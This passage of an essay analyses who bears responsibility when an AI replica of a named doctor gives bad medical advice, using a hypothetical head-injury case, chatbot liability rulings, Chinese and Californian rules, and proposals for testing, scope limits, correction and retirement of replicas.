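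If Hallam and the replica would both send him to hospital, nobody owes compensation. The developer is still responsible for giving the app and the hospital some evidence that the good answer wasn't luck, and the hospital should have seen that evidence before recommending the replica. The app should make it easy for the daughter to find urgent care. The daughter is responsible for giving the replica an accurate account, because it might have reassured her if she had left out the blood thinner. Hallam deserves only a little credit, since the base model would probably have given the same advice without her material.

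Now suppose Hallam thinks hospitals scan too many old people after minor falls. She would have told the daughter to watch the patient at home, and the replica does the same. The developer can say it delivered the faithful copy it promised, which may answer a complaint from Hallam but not one from the patient. The developer and the app's operator chose to offer her judgment on head injuries to strangers, and they could have discovered the danger by asking other doctors to check the replica's advice on emergencies.

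Hallam is responsible for the opinion, especially if she approved the replica for questions like this. But if she had seen the man herself, she might have noticed that he was slow to answer, and she would have told his daughter to call an ambulance if he became drowsy. A replica can match her verdict on a typed description without doing either. Her hospital also has to find out whether she has been giving the same advice to patients in person.

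The replica also spreads her mistake further than she could. When patients ask different doctors, the doctors' disagreements give them some protection. But Chandak and colleagues found that a language model tends to repeat its answer even where doctors disagree, so everyone who asks Hallam's replica about a head injury may get the same bad advice.

The developer and the app company are most responsible when the replica tells the man to stay home and Hallam would have sent him to hospital. They controlled the system, profited from her name, and put it on advice she would have rejected. They owe the patient compensation and Hallam a public correction. They should also search the records for other users who received similar advice and warn them. The hospital shares the blame if it recommended the replica without asking how it had been tested.

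Hallam's share of the responsibility depends on what she knew. The content of consultations with Mao's avatar goes to his workstation. If Hallam had similar access, saw several bad answers about head injuries and did nothing, she would be partly to blame. But access alone shouldn't make her responsible, because reading 10,000 consultations a day at 30 seconds each would take more than 80 hours. The daughter did nothing wrong by trusting a doctor's name that the hospital had told her to trust. It would be different if she had ignored the replica's advice to call an ambulance.

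In the remaining case, Hallam would have kept the patient at home, but the replica sends him to hospital and he survives. Making the replica agree with her would be perverse. Yet the app has misreported her opinion, and its users can't tell a helpful departure from a dangerous one. The developer should keep the advice but present it as the app's own safety rule, not as Hallam's view. It should also tell Hallam, who may have something to learn from the replica. If the hospital learns of the difference, it has to look into her practice.

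After an injury, it may be impossible to establish what Hallam would have said. She now knows about the bleeding and has every reason to believe she would have sent the patient to hospital, while the developer has as much reason to insist that the replica was faithful. A sealed answer she had given to a very similar case in a prediction test would be much better evidence than anyone's memory. The patient shouldn't have to wait for this dispute to end, since the advice was bad whoever's judgment it reflected. A fair rule would let him claim from the developer first and leave the developer and Hallam to settle their shares.

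### Company liability

No court seems to have ruled on an injury caused by a replica of a living professional, so the existing decisions on harm apply only by analogy. Julia Angwin's lawsuit against Grammarly's owner involves weak replicas of experts, but it is about the use of their names, not harm to someone who followed the advice.

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this argument, held that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make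 the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

By the same reasoning, an app's operator couldn't escape liability by treating Hallam's replica as a separate adviser, and a correct warning on another page might not help the operator. But the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. Moffatt had also asked an airline about its own rules, whereas Hallam's app would be giving medical advice on a question where doctors can reasonably disagree.

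China's Hangzhou Internet Court was more lenient in a ruling publicised in January 2026. It rejected a claim against an AI company whose chatbot had given a user false information about a university and promised compensation if the information was wrong. The court held that the chatbot couldn't make a promise on the company's behalf, and that the company was liable only if it had been at fault.

China has no specific law on how doctors, hospitals and technology companies should divide responsibility for an avatar's mistakes. In *患者自带AI诊断进诊室，医生为何先叹气？* ("Patients bring AI diagnoses to the clinic: why do doctors sigh first?"), 吕, 林 and 陈 (2026) asked the lawyer You Yunting how existing law would apply to medical AI. He said that if a hospital uses AI and follows its bad advice, the hospital is responsible to the patient first. It can then make a claim against its staff, or against the supplier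 if the system was defective. If a patient consults an AI directly, liability depends on how dangerous the question was and whether the provider gave adequate warnings. He thinks an AI should respond to potentially fatal questions about medicines by sending the user to a doctor, not by giving direct instructions.

On this account, the same bad answer from Hallam's replica could lead to different claims depending on how the daughter came to use the replica. If the hospital had made it part of her father's follow-up care, she could probably claim against the hospital first. If she had found it in an app store, she would have to show that the provider was at fault.

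### False attribution

Hallam might have a claim of her own if the replica gave dangerous advice that she would have rejected. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a psychoanalyst complained that a journalist had invented quotations from him. The US Supreme Court accepted that a made-up quotation can damage someone's reputation, either because it attributes a false claim to them or because having said it would reflect badly on them. A doctor's reputation could suffer in both ways if she seemed to have told a family to ignore a head injury.

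She would find it hard to show that readers took the replica's words for hers. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement, and a Georgia court rejected his claim in 2025. The court relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong, and the journalist hadn't believed the accusation. A replica with Hallam's photograph and voice invites more trust than a general chatbot does. But if she had agreed to the replica, the company would argue that she had accepted the risk of some mistakes.

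English law also gives people a more specific right not to have a literary work falsely attributed to them. The politician Alan Clark used it in 1998 against the *Evening Standard*, which had published spoof diaries under his name and photograph. The newspaper had named the real writer near the top of each column, but the judge found that many readers were still misled. A replica's builder who relies on a small disclaimer could face the same objection. However, nobody seems to have tested whether a chatbot's short answer counts as a literary work for this purpose.

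### Product liability

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product, in many places without proof that the manufacturer was careless. Lawyers have disagreed for years about whether software counts as a product, and advice is an even harder case. In 2021 the European Court of Justice held that wrong advice in a newspaper column didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction.

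The European Union's new product liability directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but it still doesn't treat information by itself as a product. A patient's lawyer would therefore do better to challenge the replica's design than the advice it gave, for example by arguing that any medical chatbot should tell people who take blood thinners to go to hospital after a blow to the head. The company couldn't defend the design by proving that Hallam would have given the same bad advice, because liability depends on how safe the product was.

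In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself sued the maker of a chatbot that played a fictional character. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida made a similar distinction between the app's design and the ideas it expressed, and allowed product liability claims about the design to go ahead. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the design was defective.

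吕 and colleagues describe a pending case that is closer to medicine. In May 2026, the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI. They say that ChatGPT suggested a dose of the sedative alprazolam after he felt sick from taking kratom, a plant drug, and that he died after taking drugs and alcohol. They allege that the model's design was defective and its safeguards inadequate. OpenAI denies the allegations. ChatGPT wasn't imitating a particular doctor, so even a judgment for the parents wouldn't settle how much responsibility a replica's target should bear.

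### Implied licences

Other rules apply even if no one is harmed. Since January 2026, California has prohibited AI systems from using language, in advertising or in operation, that implies a licensed health professional is providing the advice. The obvious targets are chatbots that call themselves doctors. A replica is a harder case because "Dr Ruth Hallam, geriatrician" accurately describes a real, licensed doctor, and only the suggestion that she is answering is false. The statute's wording seems broad enough to cover that suggestion, but no regulator or court is known to have applied it to a replica.

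Such questions may soon matter to Ant, which plans to launch an international version of its app in several countries, according to Yicai's *Ant's AI Health Management App to Offer Medical Suggestions via Videos* (2026).

China's 2022 rules on internet diagnosis apply more directly to doctors' avatars. They forbid AI software to impersonate a doctor, take the doctor's place in providing diagnosis and treatment, or generate prescriptions automatically. AQ's avatars avoid the ban by offering only health information. Health information is enough to answer the question about cooking wine, but not the one about the man who hit his head, because any useful reply to his daughter tells her whether he needs urgent care. That is a clinical decision even if the app labels it health information.

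Chinese law also restricts AI figures in advertising. 杭州网's *AI医生形象带货卖药 责任谁来担* (2026), a report on invented "doctors" who sell medicines online, quotes legal experts who think a digital figure can endorse a product only if there is a real person behind it who can be held responsible. Hallam would be the real person behind her replica, but she wouldn't have seen the product or the advice, so a replica that recommends a particular medicine in an app with its own pharmacy would raise much the same problem.

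### Digital duplicates

In 2024 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed a "minimally viable permissibility principle" for when making a replica is acceptable at all. It permits a digital duplicate if the person consents to its creation and continued use, the duplicate does at least some good, the people who deal with it know what it is, someone takes suitable steps to limit the harm, and the situation doesn't call for the real person's presence.

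The list doesn't mention faithfulness. A replica of Hallam could meet every condition while seldom agreeing with her, as long as it gave safe, standard advice, she had consented, and users knew they were talking to an AI. One could reasonably read transparency as including telling users how often the replica departs from her, but that makes the principle much more demanding, since hardly any builder could currently supply the figure.

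Danaher and Nyholm also asked whether duplicates would make people less scarce and therefore less valuable. They thought copies might reduce some kinds of value but could also let a person do more good, which is roughly what Mao says about his avatar. In a reply, Cristina Voinea and colleagues, including some of the AUTOGEN team, drew attention to "relational scarcity". People value a relationship partly because the other person chose to spend limited time and attention on them. A patient who talks to Mao's avatar for twenty minutes takes none of his time, and he may never know that she exists, in which case he can't feel obliged to call her if she gets worse.

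In an older debate about whether anyone is responsible for what a learning machine does, Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that its makers may not control it well enough to deserve blame, which leaves a "responsibility gap". Nyholm, writing about automated cars, replied that people usually set these machines' goals, supervise them and can update them, so we should look to those people when assigning responsibility. His view fits replicas better. Even if the developer could not have predicted the bad answer about the head injury, it could predict that the replica would sometimes depart from Hallam, and it chose how much to test before putting her name on it.

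### Testing before release

The developer should have to have the replica tested separately for faithfulness and safety. A prediction test shows whether the replica decides as Hallam would, but a perfect score would also mean that it had copied her dangerous opinion about head injuries, so other doctors have to check whether its advice is safe. The developer should pay for both tests, since it profits from the replica, but someone with no stake in the result should run them.

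Random samples of ordinary questions can easily miss rare dangers. If reviewers read 300 answers and find nothing dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 36,800 dangerous consultations a year for an avatar as busy as Mao's. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would have to read about 30,000 answers and find no dangerous ones. Reviewers can test more efficiently by writing cases in which a wrong answer could kill someone and testing those heavily.

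The developer has to repeat the tests when the base model changes. Shen reports in *Ant Group ramps up healthcare presence as 'AI doctors' gain popularity* that Ant's avatars run on its medical model. In November 2026, Ant released a new family of medical models, LingSante. If Ant moved the avatars to LingSante, 2,000 replicas could start giving different advice on the same day, even though none of the doctors had changed their minds.

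### A stated scope

"Health information only" is too vague to serve as a limit. A better statement would list the kinds of questions the replica has passed tests on and the kinds it must refuse. Hallam's replica could explain what a blood thinner does and help a family prepare for an appointment, but not advise anyone to stop a medicine or stay away from hospital. The developer should build these limits into the system so that a frightened user doesn't have to remember them.

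Qiao makes a similar point about Zijing's avatars. He thinks developers need a threshold that an avatar must pass before it may take part in a given stage of care, and that the threshold should vary by setting. A replica might qualify to take a patient's history long before it qualifies to suggest a treatment.

### Correction by the target

The target needs a way to find mistakes as well as a right to complain about them. Each week, the developer could send Hallam a random sample of answers and every answer that a user or another doctor has challenged. The developer should pay her for the time she spends reviewing them, and she should have the power to stop the replica from answering questions on a subject while the developer investigates.

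AQ already offers human review. Ant Group (2026) says users can ask doctors from leading hospitals to check an AI answer in 16 specialties, and *蚂蚁集团周志峰：阿福探索“AI回复+医生把关* (赵, 2026) reports that these doctors can approve, correct or add to it. This should catch some bad advice, but users have to ask for the review, and people who find an answer convincing are less likely to ask. The reviewer may also not be the doctor whose avatar gave the answer, and the review then checks whether the answer is sound, not whether it is faithful to that doctor.

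Zhou Zhifeng, an Ant vice-president, thinks AI could eventually run low-risk services under supervision, as long as doctors can always take over. When the AI is a replica, the target should be able to take over too, as well as the doctor on duty, because the target, in this case Hallam, is most likely to notice when an answer is acceptable but not the one she would give.

### When the target changes their mind

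If a new trial persuades Hallam to send more patients for scans, she should tell the developer, because she may be the only one who knows her view has changed. The developer then has to remove or mark the outdated passages, add her new view, and write test cases to check that the replica's answers reflect it. Until it passes, the replica should decline to answer questions on that subject. If the old advice was dangerous, the app should also notify the people who received it.

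People don't always notice that their views have changed, so the developer could ask Hallam to answer some of the original test cases again each year. If her answers changed by more than her usual inconsistency would explain, the developer would need to update the replica even if she had reported no change.

### Retirement

The agreement with the target should say when the replica must be withdrawn, even if people still use it: on the target's death, a withdrawal of consent, the loss of a licence, a failed retest, or a period in which nobody has reviewed its answers. Retirement is a subtler problem. Hallam might be happy for her replica to continue, but she would no longer see patients, and within a few years neither she nor the replica would be a reliable guide to how a practising geriatrician in her position would decide.

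On retirement, the app should stop the replica from answering, tell regular users why, and direct them to a doctor or service that can take over. It shouldn't quietly replace the replica with a general assistant that keeps Hallam's photograph. The developer may need to keep a sealed copy of the replica for some years, because a harmed patient may have to prove what the replica told him and how it came to say it. That conflicts with a target's wish to have everything deleted, so Hallam should know before she agrees how long the copy will exist and who can open it.
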